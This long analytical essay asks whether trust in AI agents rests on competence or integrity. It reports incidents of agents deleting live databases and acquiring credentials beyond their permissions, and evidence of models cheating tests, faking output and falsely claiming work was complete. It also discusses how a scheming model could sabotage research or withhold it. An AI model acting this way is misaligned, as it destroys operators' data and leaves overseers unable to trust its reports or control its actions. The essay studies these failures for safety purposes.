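In a smaller study, *Is This Even Relevant?*, Capiola, Fox and colleagues asked 50 people online to imagine a safety job, monitoring a public venue with a partner they had never met. Participants considered 36 traits one at a time and most often judged reliability relevant (48 of 50). On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their likelihood of relying on a reliable partner at 6.2, an inexperienced one at 3.2 and an unreliable one at 1.6, so people seem more willing to accept inexperience than unreliability. However, they were rating words in a questionnaire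 and had nothing at stake.

### What organisations do when they cannot check

The management scholar William Ouchi offered a reason why character might matter more in research. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), he asked whether an organisation can measure the output of a piece of work, and whether it understands the process well enough to tell workers what to do. A fashion boutique cannot write down how to choose next season's clothes, but it can count sales. A tin-can factory knows what each step should be, so it can supervise the work as it happens.

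A research laboratory can't supervise scientists very well by judging their results or by checking that they followed a procedure. If a scientist has produced nothing after two years, the director may not be able to tell bad work from bad luck, and there is no procedure for making discoveries that the scientist could have followed. Ouchi argued that organisations in this position rely on what he called clan control. They choose people carefully and train them over a long period to share the organisation's values, so that they will do the right thing unsupervised.

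This is close to the view that hard-to-check research depends mainly on integrity and benevolence. In the formula for expected losses, a laboratory that cannot raise its detection rates tries to lower *m*, the probability that it has hired someone disposed to sabotage. But Ouchi was describing how organisations cope, and they may choose people for their values because they have no better option, even if the method works badly. Laboratories also select hard for skill, and a committed scientist who misunderstands statistics will still publish wrong results.

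In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis revisited their 1995 model and treated control systems as an alternative to trust. In their model, people take a risk when their trust at least matches the risk they perceive. If it doesn't, controls can make up the difference by lowering the risk. For example, a manager who would not let a new employee sign contracts for a million pounds might let the same employee sign for a thousand, with a second signature.

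On this account, a company can decide for each task how much to control and how much to trust, while Ouchi's laboratory has little choice. The employee's case also shows that controls can substitute for more than one component of trustworthiness, since a second signature might catch either a fraud or a misplaced decimal point.

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis also proposed, according to Capiola and colleagues, that ability and integrity shape trust early on, before people have time to learn whether someone cares about their interests. If so, benevolence may be the hardest of the three to establish before handing over work.

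### What experts do when clients cannot tell

A car owner who hears a strange noise may not know whether the car needs a new filter or a new engine. Economists call such a repair a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge what was needed, sometimes even after the repair. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) set up a market for credence goods in a laboratory with 936 students.

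Each buyer was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller found out which one the buyer needed. An adequate treatment was worth 10 to the buyer, and an inadequate one nothing. Sellers posted their prices first, and buyers then chose to trade or walk away with 1.6. If a buyer traded, the seller could cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for the expensive treatment after doing the cheap one. Participants played 16 rounds for real money.

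The experimenters switched four conditions on and off, which made 16 versions of the market. Under liability, sellers had to provide a treatment that was good enough. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they had actually provided. In some versions buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and in some they could choose among four sellers. The table shows the results for the versions with neither recognition nor choice.

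| | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Did too little when the buyer needed the expensive treatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Charged for the expensive treatment after doing the cheap one | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Liability worked, partly because the rules of the game made the worst kind of cheating impossible. Verifiability, surprisingly, made little difference to how often sellers provided too little treatment. In theory it should have worked as well as liability, because a seller can set prices of 6 and 10, earn 4 on either treatment, and so have no reason to lie. Buyers should then trust sellers who price this way. But sellers chose prices with equal margins only about 4 per cent of the time. Without liability,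 buyers earned about 1 per round on average, so they would have done better to walk away.

Verifying that someone did the work does not establish that it was the right work. An AI agent's log can show that it ran all twelve experiments in a safety assessment, just as the old filter in the boot of the car can show that it was replaced, but not that they were the right twelve. Liability would be more useful, but Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability needs an outcome that people can verify, and that even in medicine a court may struggle to establish whether a treatment has stopped a patient's pain. The billing company can insist on correct bills, but a company that commissions a safety assessment may have no comparable test. It would then have to rely on verifying that the work was done, which had little effect in the experiment.

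Reputation alone made buyers more trusting but did not make sellers more trustworthy. When buyers could recognise sellers but had no other protection, trade rose from 45 to 63 per cent, yet sellers did too little about as often as before (56 per cent, against 53). Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation worked well in earlier experiments because buyers in them always found out when a seller had cheated. Reputation seemed more useful when combined with verifiability. With both, and a choice of sellers, the share who did too little was 36 per cent, compared with 60 under verifiability alone.

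Sellers always knew what the buyer needed, so the experiment holds competence fixed and cannot show whether it matters more than integrity. It does show how much people differ in integrity when cheating is profitable. With no safeguard, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round, while 29 per cent always provided the cheap one and charged the higher price, so an average rate of cheating would be a poor guide to either group.

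Removing the temptation to cheat may not be enough. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller under verifiability makes a profit of 2 on either treatment. A buyer who needs the cheap treatment gains 6 from it, but only 2 if the seller provides the expensive one instead. Sellers provided the expensive one in 38 per cent of such cases. Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer and were willing to hurt the buyer to narrow the gap, since it cost them nothing. These sellers kept to the rule about honest charging, so their choice looks more like a failure of benevolence than of integrity.

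Outside the laboratory, clients who know more may get better treatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review research on second opinions and on separating diagnosis from treatment. A second opinion helps most if the person giving it has nothing to gain from the answer.

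### Error and misconduct in published research

Retracted scientific papers offer at best a rough comparison of dishonesty with error. In *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (2012), Fang, Steen and Casadevall examined 2,047 retracted biomedical and life-science papers and attributed 67.4 per cent of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3 per cent to error. The misconduct figure includes duplicate publication (14.2 per cent) and plagiarism (9.8 per cent), which are dishonest but need not make a finding false. Fraud and suspected fraud accounted for 43.4 per cent of retractions, about twice the share for error.

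That does not mean fraud spoils twice as much research as error does. A journal retracts a paper only if somebody notices a problem, pursues it and persuades the editors that it is serious. Honest mistakes often lead to a published correction or a later paper with a different result, and many lead to nothing. An accusation of fraud is more likely to start an investigation, which may cover all of the author's work and lead to a batch of retractions.

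Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose that out of 10,000 papers, 1,000 contain a serious honest error and 50 are fraudulent. If journals retract 1 per cent of the papers with errors and 40 per cent of the fraudulent ones, they will retract 10 papers for error and 20 for fraud. Fraud then accounts for twice as many retractions, as in the real data, although error is 20 times as common. Retractions could also understate fraud, since careful fraud may never be detected.

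Planting errors avoids part of this problem. Schroter and colleagues sent three test papers, each containing nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper. Training made little difference, with averages of 2.7 and 3.0 for the later papers.

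That is a detection rate of roughly 30 per cent for serious honest errors, about the same as the invented figure in the research case above. Several reviewers working separately would catch more, unless they tended to miss the same errors. At this rate, a journal that uses one reviewer per paper relies heavily on its authors' competence, however honest they are. The planted errors were mistakes of method and reporting that a careful reader could find in the text. Made-up data may leave no such trace, so the trial doesn't show how often reviewers would catch an author who tried to deceive them.

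## Do monitored operational tasks depend mainly on competence and reliability?

The sellers in the credence-goods experiment could cheat because buyers never learned what they needed. By contrast, a company whose AI agent deploys changes to its billing software knows what a correct bill looks like. Its engineers can write tests before the agent starts, and a wrong total will fail a test whatever the agent reports. Mistakes that get past the tests tend to surface within days, as failed payments or complaints. After a few thousand releases, the company can also calculate from its records how often the agent gets things wrong.

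All this reduces what the company has to take on trust. If results come quickly, the engineers will soon discover a false claim, and if they can restore the previous version, it will do little harm. The main remaining worry is how often the agent makes mistakes and whether that rate will hold next month, which is a matter of competence and reliability.

The argument is sound within limits, but it depends on the tests, the backups and the record as much as on the agent. It also assumes that agents still make enough honest mistakes to be a concern.

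### How often do agents fall short?

Agents still make many mistakes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a coding benchmark that scores agents' changes to open-source software by whether they are good enough to merge into the project. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent in October, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The score is a weighted total, so it isn't the share of changes a maintainer would accept. The weaknesses Cognition describes are mostly failures of judgement rather than honesty: models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change.

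Results on paid freelance work are similar, though they have improved very quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in the paper that introduced the index, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025). Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Much of this work is less routine than deploying software, so the index probably understates how well agents do at ordinary operations. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

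The Center for AI Safety found that agents also tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by having a separate agent criticise each draft. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

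So competence is still a large part of the problem, though its share may shrink if the scores keep rising this fast.

### What a high average hides

These scores are averages, but a company may run the same agent thousands of times. Suppose two agents each succeed at 90 per cent of a company's jobs, which are split evenly among ten kinds. One agent always succeeds at nine kinds and always fails at the tenth. The other fails one time in ten at every kind. In 10,000 runs, each will fail about 1,000 times. The company can give the tenth kind of job to a person and use the first agent for the rest without any failures. It can't do this with the second agent, whose failures are spread across every kind of job. On the consistency score described earlier, the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.64.

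Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all 15 models they tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. From one run to the next, agents tended to choose similar types of action but in a different order, which makes their logs harder to audit.

Most models were robust to failing tools and changed data formats, but many were oddly sensitive to the wording of an instruction, so "cancel my subscription" might work where "end my plan" did not. Newer models were more predictable in one respect, because their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on open-ended tasks they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, which is a problem for a company that wants to review only the doubtful deployments.

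Overall reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on open-ended tasks such as web research. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured work may make consistent behaviour easier. If so, a company has the best chance of getting a reliable agent for operational work. The evidence is thin, though, because the customer-service test had only 26 usable tasks and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

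An average also doesn't show how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose, in an invented example, that the billing agent succeeds in 99.9 per cent of deployments and that one failure in 20 destroys data. A company that makes 10,000 deployments a year should expect ten failures and has a 39 per cent chance of losing data at least once. A pilot of 500 deployments has less than a 3 per cent chance of including such a loss. To be 95 per cent confident that data loss occurs in no more than one in 20,000 deployments, the company would need about 60,000 consecutive deployments without any.

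A long record is therefore good for measuring common errors but nearly useless for measuring rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good ordinary behaviour can't hide the occasional catastrophe. They also note that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

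### What failed when agents damaged live systems?

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). This erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When questioned, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands.

The agent clearly broke a rule, but whether that was a failure of integrity depends on why. It lacked integrity, in the sense used here, if it took the freeze into account and carried on anyway, but if it lost track of the freeze halfway through a long session, the fault was closer to unreliability. The agent also seems to have failed to report honestly, despite its admission. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, said that it had produced fake data and misleading test results. It also told him that a rollback was impossible when the rollback actually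 worked, though that may have been an honest mistake.

The second case is harder to classify. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had encountered a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It then used an access token with broad permissions to send the cloud provider, Railway, a single command that deleted the database and its backups.

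OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", which would be a failure of competence. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) says the agent ignored instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked, which sounds more like a failure of integrity. Both accounts could be true if the agent did not realise what its command would destroy.

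The agent's account, quoted in the title of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, is candid about the damage, but it may not explain why the agent acted. A language model can produce a fluent confession without any accurate record of its reasons. One event also isn't enough to judge the agent's consistency. PocketOS would have to recreate the situation and run the agent through it many times to learn whether it usually deletes the database or this was a rare failure.

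Whether the agent was confused or disobedient may matter less to the company than what the agent had permission to do. A narrower token would have prevented it from deleting the database in either case. Tom's Hardware reported that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed "systemic failures" at the service providers. The backups were supposed to make mistakes reversible, but the same command could delete them too, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

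Neither case suggests sabotage, and the database that Claude Opus 5 destroyed after mistaking it for a test copy looks like a failure of competence. This supports the view only modestly, because the Replit agent also gave misleading reports. Published incidents also can't show that breaches of integrity are rare, because people notice a missing database within minutes, while an agent that quietly skips a check is unlikely to make the news.

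### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The error rate discussed so far was measured on a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that it may not carry over when a company splits a job among several agents. They compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as coders.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the exercise, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up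 as well as how well they could program.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone.

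To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent ran the finished software on real data, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. On average, agents noticed harm in only 27 per cent of ordinary teams' sepsis runs. Across all five models, a lone agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. The researchers propose that this is due to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

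That explanation fits the sepsis task much better than the recommender task, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap and the effect was not statistically significant. Even for sepsis, Srinivasan and colleagues observed but did not control how often agents tested and fixed the software, so they can't be sure how much of the gap those behaviours caused.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only with some models. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

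| Change to the team | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder leads on safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead had authority to change any file, no matter who wrote it. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious without making them test more. Combining the two was the most dependable remedy. On tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, a similar arrangement with an independent ethics lead also worked best for Opus 4.1. All the models tested were Anthropic's Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

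Diffusion of responsibility can be a failure of competence or of integrity. Lack of technical skill can't explain it, since the same model did better alone. The coders weren't breaking rules either. They kept to their own parts of the job, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents who go beyond their assignments can also cause harm. Failing to run the finished software before it starts making decisions about patients is poor judgement, which belongs under competence. But an agent that sees most sepsis cases going untreated and signs off its work without mentioning it is not reporting honestly.

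Most ordinary teams never reached that second test, because no agent had noticed the harm. The failure therefore looks mainly like one of judgement, and the division of labour helped to cause it. The sepsis task supports this view, since making one agent the safety lead closed the whole average gap without changing the model's skill or honesty.

### Operational work that still demands integrity

Restoring the old billing software does not recover money sent to the wrong account or undo a debt collector's letter that has already reached a customer. When an action is irreversible, detecting a mistake quickly may not help, which could be why firefighters care so much about one another's integrity. The company can require a person to approve such actions, but the approver will often rely on the agent's description of the planned action. If the agent overstates what the user has authorised, as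 Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes did, the approval is a much weaker safeguard.

Broad access rights create a similar problem, because they let an agent do damage well outside its task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents that exploited a flaw to take full control of a machine at OpenAI, then gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI said the models had been trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, which is an ordinary goal. A less skilled agent might have got stuck at the first machine. These agents would have been safer with a firmer habit of staying within their permissions, but not with more competence.

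Some operational tasks change the checks a company relies on. Suppose the billing company asks its agent to make the tests run faster, and the agent deletes the slowest ones. The agent has clearly and immediately met its goal, since the tests now take four minutes instead of forty. But every later deployment is tested less thoroughly, and the company's error record improves because it catches fewer errors. An agent that maintains logs, backups or permissions can weaken checks in the same way. In another of the test runs that Axios describes, a model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Once agents can issue their own credentials, the company can no longer rely on its list of permissions to know what they can do.

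Harm can also build up too slowly for anyone to notice. If a change rounds each bill up by an average of 0.4 pence and the company sends two million bills a month, it overcharges customers by £8,000 a month, but no customer has much reason to complain. An incompetent agent could easily make that mistake. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues. But if the agent knew about the rounding and took a shortcut to finish the job, an honest note in its report would be the company's best chance of an early warning. Security holes and badly structured code can also stay hidden for months, and later releases may come to depend on them, which makes it harder to restore an old version.

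The results of operational tasks are usually observable, but someone still has to look at them and act in time. Axios reported that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before its models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the sepsis experiment, the agents had data on which they could have tested the finished software, but in most ordinary teams nobody noticed the harm.

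Automated review does not necessarily solve this. One Remote Labor Index project required a picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety calls the picture "faked". A person can catch the deception by opening the 3D file, but an automated judge that struggles with the software may never inspect it. When the center tried such a judge on GPT-5.5's work, the judge rated 17.9 per cent of the projects at least as good as a professional's, while human judges rated 6.25 per cent that highly.

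## Why would hard-to-check research depend mainly on integrity?

Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the bathroom picture was a fake. Research often can't be checked that quickly. A reviewer who doubts a six-month study may need six months to repeat it, and if nobody does, everyone who uses the study is taking the researcher's word for it.

In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), the philosopher John Hardwig argued from what he called the principle of testimony, as Rolin explains in *Trust in Science*. Under this principle, if you have good reasons to believe that a colleague has good reasons for a claim, you also have good reasons to believe the claim, even if you never see the evidence. Scientists need this principle because many projects are too large for one person. But you still need a reason to think that your colleague has good reasons, and Hardwig argued that this depends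 on the colleague's character, both moral and epistemic (to do with knowledge).

On this account, a trustworthy colleague is honest, competent in the subject, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of their knowledge. Honesty belongs to integrity in the sense used here, while skill and self-assessment belong to competence. Conscientiousness could belong to either. Hardwig also thought competence depends partly on character, because it takes self-discipline to keep up with a field.

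So Hardwig's argument makes research depend on competence as well as honesty. Putting integrity first also assumes that the usual checks catch mistakes better than deceit. In *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, Desmond says this of peer review, where reviewers mainly look for honest errors. If so, readers have to rely more on trust for researchers' honesty than for their competence. The gap may not be large, though, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the planted errors too.

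Rolin also describes a distinction from Susann Wagenknecht, who studied research groups. Dependence on a colleague is "translucent" if you could have done the work yourself and "opaque" if you lack the expertise. A safety researcher who could have run an AI agent's experiments can spot-check them, but one who can't follow the agent's argument gains little from rereading it. Wagenknecht found that scientists rarely rely on trust alone, and that they also question their colleagues and judge their explanations. This is probably a weaker test of a language model, because it can explain almost anything fluently.

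### Can replication and reputation do the job instead?

*Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, by Miller and Freiman, summarises how Blais explained honest science in 1987 without assuming that scientists have good character. Blais treated reporting to a colleague as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the "tit for tat" strategy, researchers reward colleagues who report reliably and punish those who don't, so honesty requires only an interest in future dealings.

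Reputation can keep people honest even when deceit is hard to spot, but only if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exchange is worth 3 to each of two researchers if both are honest and 1 if neither is, while someone who deceives an honest colleague gets 5. One researcher deceives every time, and once the colleague finds out, the colleague deceives in return from then on, so each gets 1. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another exchange after each one, the deceiver does worse on average than by staying honest as long as the colleague has more than an 11 per cent chance of discovering each deception. If the chance of another exchange is only 60 per cent, that threshold rises to 67 per cent.

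According to Miller and Freiman, the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold objects that some exchanges happen only once, some researchers never learn that a colleague has deceived them, and junior researchers are in no position to retaliate. Hardwig objected that real penalties for fraud were often absent or ineffective, and concluded that there are no "people-proof" institutions (quoted in Rolin). Bruner's *Policing Epistemic Communities* (2013) gives more support to Blais's side. In Bruner's model, scientists can investigate their peers' findings as well as do their own research, and in many cases this keeps honesty high.

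Desmond argues that paying people to repeat studies, in the hope of exposing more deceit, can't justify trust among scientists who care only about credit, because authors can choose which version of a claim to publish. Suppose a finding earns 10 units of credit if others replicate it, 6 if their attempt is inconclusive, 3 if nobody tries and 0 if they try and it fails. (The figures are invented, but the order is Desmond's.) An author can state the finding precisely, with a 50 per cent chance that it would replicate, or so loosely that no attempt could settle it. If others try to replicate 20 per cent of findings, the precise claim earns 3.4 on average and the loose one 3.6. If they try 80 per cent, the precise claim earns 4.6 and the loose one 5.4, so more replication increases the advantage of being vague. But an author whose precise claim had a better than 60 per cent chance of replicating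 would earn more by publishing that version, so replication does reward authors who have solid work to publish.

Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that science doesn't need trust. Even the best baseball hitters miss more often than they hit, so a manager relies on them without trusting them to succeed. Scientists can likewise assume that a colleague is able to give well-founded reports and is trying to, without assuming that any particular report is well founded. This view lowers the competence required of a colleague much more than the integrity required, because a manager can plan around a hitter's frequent misses only if the hitter isn't trying to lose.

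A company that uses AIs as researchers has some advantages over Hardwig's scientists. It owns the agents' logs, can rerun many experiments cheaply, and can withdraw a model it distrusts. *Collusive Adversarial Replication* argues that random audits and automated tests can improve on current replication practices, and both should be easier to arrange for software agents than for universities.

Reputation carries over less well to AI. Companies replace models within months, and one model's good record is limited evidence about its successor. Tit for tat also assumes that the other party cares about future dealings, which an AI agent may not. The nearest equivalent is training, where graders reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. But if the graders can't distinguish a thorough study from one that only looks thorough, they will reward looking thorough, and may end up with a model like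 Desmond's credit-seeking author. Replication also has a weakness, because a second copy of the same model may share the first one's habits.

### Why research offers so many openings

Even if a rerun confirms every number, the conclusion may be misleading, because researchers make many choices that affect it. Suppose an agent studies whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. The agent could count only lies, or also count answers that leave out things the user needs to know. Suppose also that the model lies in 2 per cent of its answers. If the lies are independent, it will lie at least once in about 64 per cent of conversations with 50 answers. The agent could report either percentage, so its choice of measure can make the same behaviour look rare or common.

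The choice of comparison matters as much. Before the new training, the model lied in 10 per cent of answers, so 2 per cent is a large improvement. But if the company's current product lies in 1 per cent, the new model lies twice as often. The agent could truthfully report either "a fivefold reduction in lying" or "frequent lies in long conversations".

Two options each for the question, the measure and the comparison make eight possible studies. If a training method has no effect and each study has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will seem to show an effect. The chance is usually lower in practice because the studies share data. A careful researcher makes these choices in advance or reports all the results, but someone who reads only the published version can't tell whether the researcher did either. A billing test that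 compares a total with the right answer leaves little room for such choices.

Researchers also have to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose work Rolin discusses, argues that this takes a moral judgement about the consequences of being wrong. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a company should release the model only if the probability of danger is below about 1 per cent. If it would be ten times as bad, the limit is about 9 per cent, so a model with an estimated 5 per cent probability of danger would pass only the second standard. The company can set the standard, but it then relies on the agent to apply it even when the answer is unwelcome.

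### What scheming would add

An agent could make all these choices badly without meaning any harm. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers what changes if the agent might be scheming.

Carlsmith separates evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the AI and its training. This resembles Hardwig's point that people who can't judge a claim directly have to judge its source. But a scheming AI may behave well in tests for strategic reasons, which makes evidence about the source less reliable. People then have to depend more on judging the output, which they struggle to do when research is hard to check. This is a stronger reason than Hardwig's to think that such research depends on integrity, although it applies only if scheming is a real possibility.

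Evaluation also has to meet a higher standard when the work may be sabotaged. Carlsmith compares an employee who makes mistakes, or who wants a good performance review, with one who wants the company to fail. The employee who wants a good review needs the work to look good only until the review is over, whereas a saboteur may want the damage to stay hidden for years. Fields such as physics and biology have a good record of evaluating research, but they have rarely faced much active sabotage, so their record is less reassuring than it seems.

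A schemer might also withhold good research. Suppose an agent could solve ten problems but hands over sound solutions to only four. A reviewer who catches every bad result will find nothing wrong, and the company will conclude that the agent isn't very capable. Carlsmith leaves open whether an AI could get away with this on tasks whose results people can check.

Comparisons with other fields also become less informative when an AI may be scheming, because a schemer might have no reason to interfere with work in a field like chemistry. Good work by AI agents in chemistry would normally be a reason for optimism about alignment research, if alignment research is no harder to evaluate. With possible schemers, that work may still be evidence of their skill at alignment research, but it doesn't show that they would behave as well there.

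In 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that it was plausible the first models able to automate alignment research would not be scheming either. Carlsmith also thought that people might get useful work even from schemers, although the idea "should scare us", and was more hopeful about doing so in research that people can test by experiment.

### What AI systems do without a hidden plan

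In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reports seeing the careless overselling described earlier, and similar faults, mostly on large or difficult tasks that automated tests could not easily check.

In one example of overselling, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one job before another has finished. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. The model presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Finishing the conversion took several more prompts.

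To keep the model from stopping early, Greenblatt made it work through a checklist before finishing. When a reviewing AI pointed out missing work, the model cited time limits that did not exist. Sometimes it certified that it had completed the checklist when it had not.

Greenblatt saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, which cheated well over half the time on some sets of very hard tasks. In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to describe and merge several solutions, and it did not point out that one had got its high score by blatant cheating until Greenblatt asked. Separate AI reviewers helped, but the write-ups persuaded some of them that cheating was fine. Runs that cheated could also look better than honest ones while achieving less.

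Greenblatt calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes mainly from training on hard-to-check tasks, where graders reward work that looks good. If so, integrity would matter more in research even without sabotage, because agents would misreport more often where checking is weakest.

The evidence is one heavy user's experience, plus other people's impressions. It shows convincingly that these failures happen, but not how often other users encounter them. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and says this makes the problems more common. The tasks that were hard to check were often also long and difficult, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from weak checking. Both models have since been replaced. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70 per cent chance that these particular behaviours would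 be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer.

### How often do models cheat or misreport?

Controlled tests give rates, though for narrower behaviour. The 45 per cent cheating rate given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from an Anthropic test in which the task can't be done and the right response is to say so. Anthropic counts how often the model tries to cheat the tests instead, with and without an instruction not to. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results.

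| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a test with 40 attempts. If that is right, the instruction cut Opus 4.7's cheating from 18 attempts to 5. But someone has to remember to give the instruction, and an agent with integrity would not need it. The instruction also doesn't always work. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports results from impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. With the instruction, Mythos Preview's cheating fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent.

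Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured false reporting instead. It gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely reported completing it in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. This figure isn't comparable with the 45 per cent for Opus 4.7, because a model can cheat and admit it, or claim success without trying.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the evaluator METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly tested model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. An agent's dishonesty can therefore make its competence almost impossible to measure.

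Newer models do much better on some tests. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 per cent of cases when tested without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6 per cent for Fable 5 and 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

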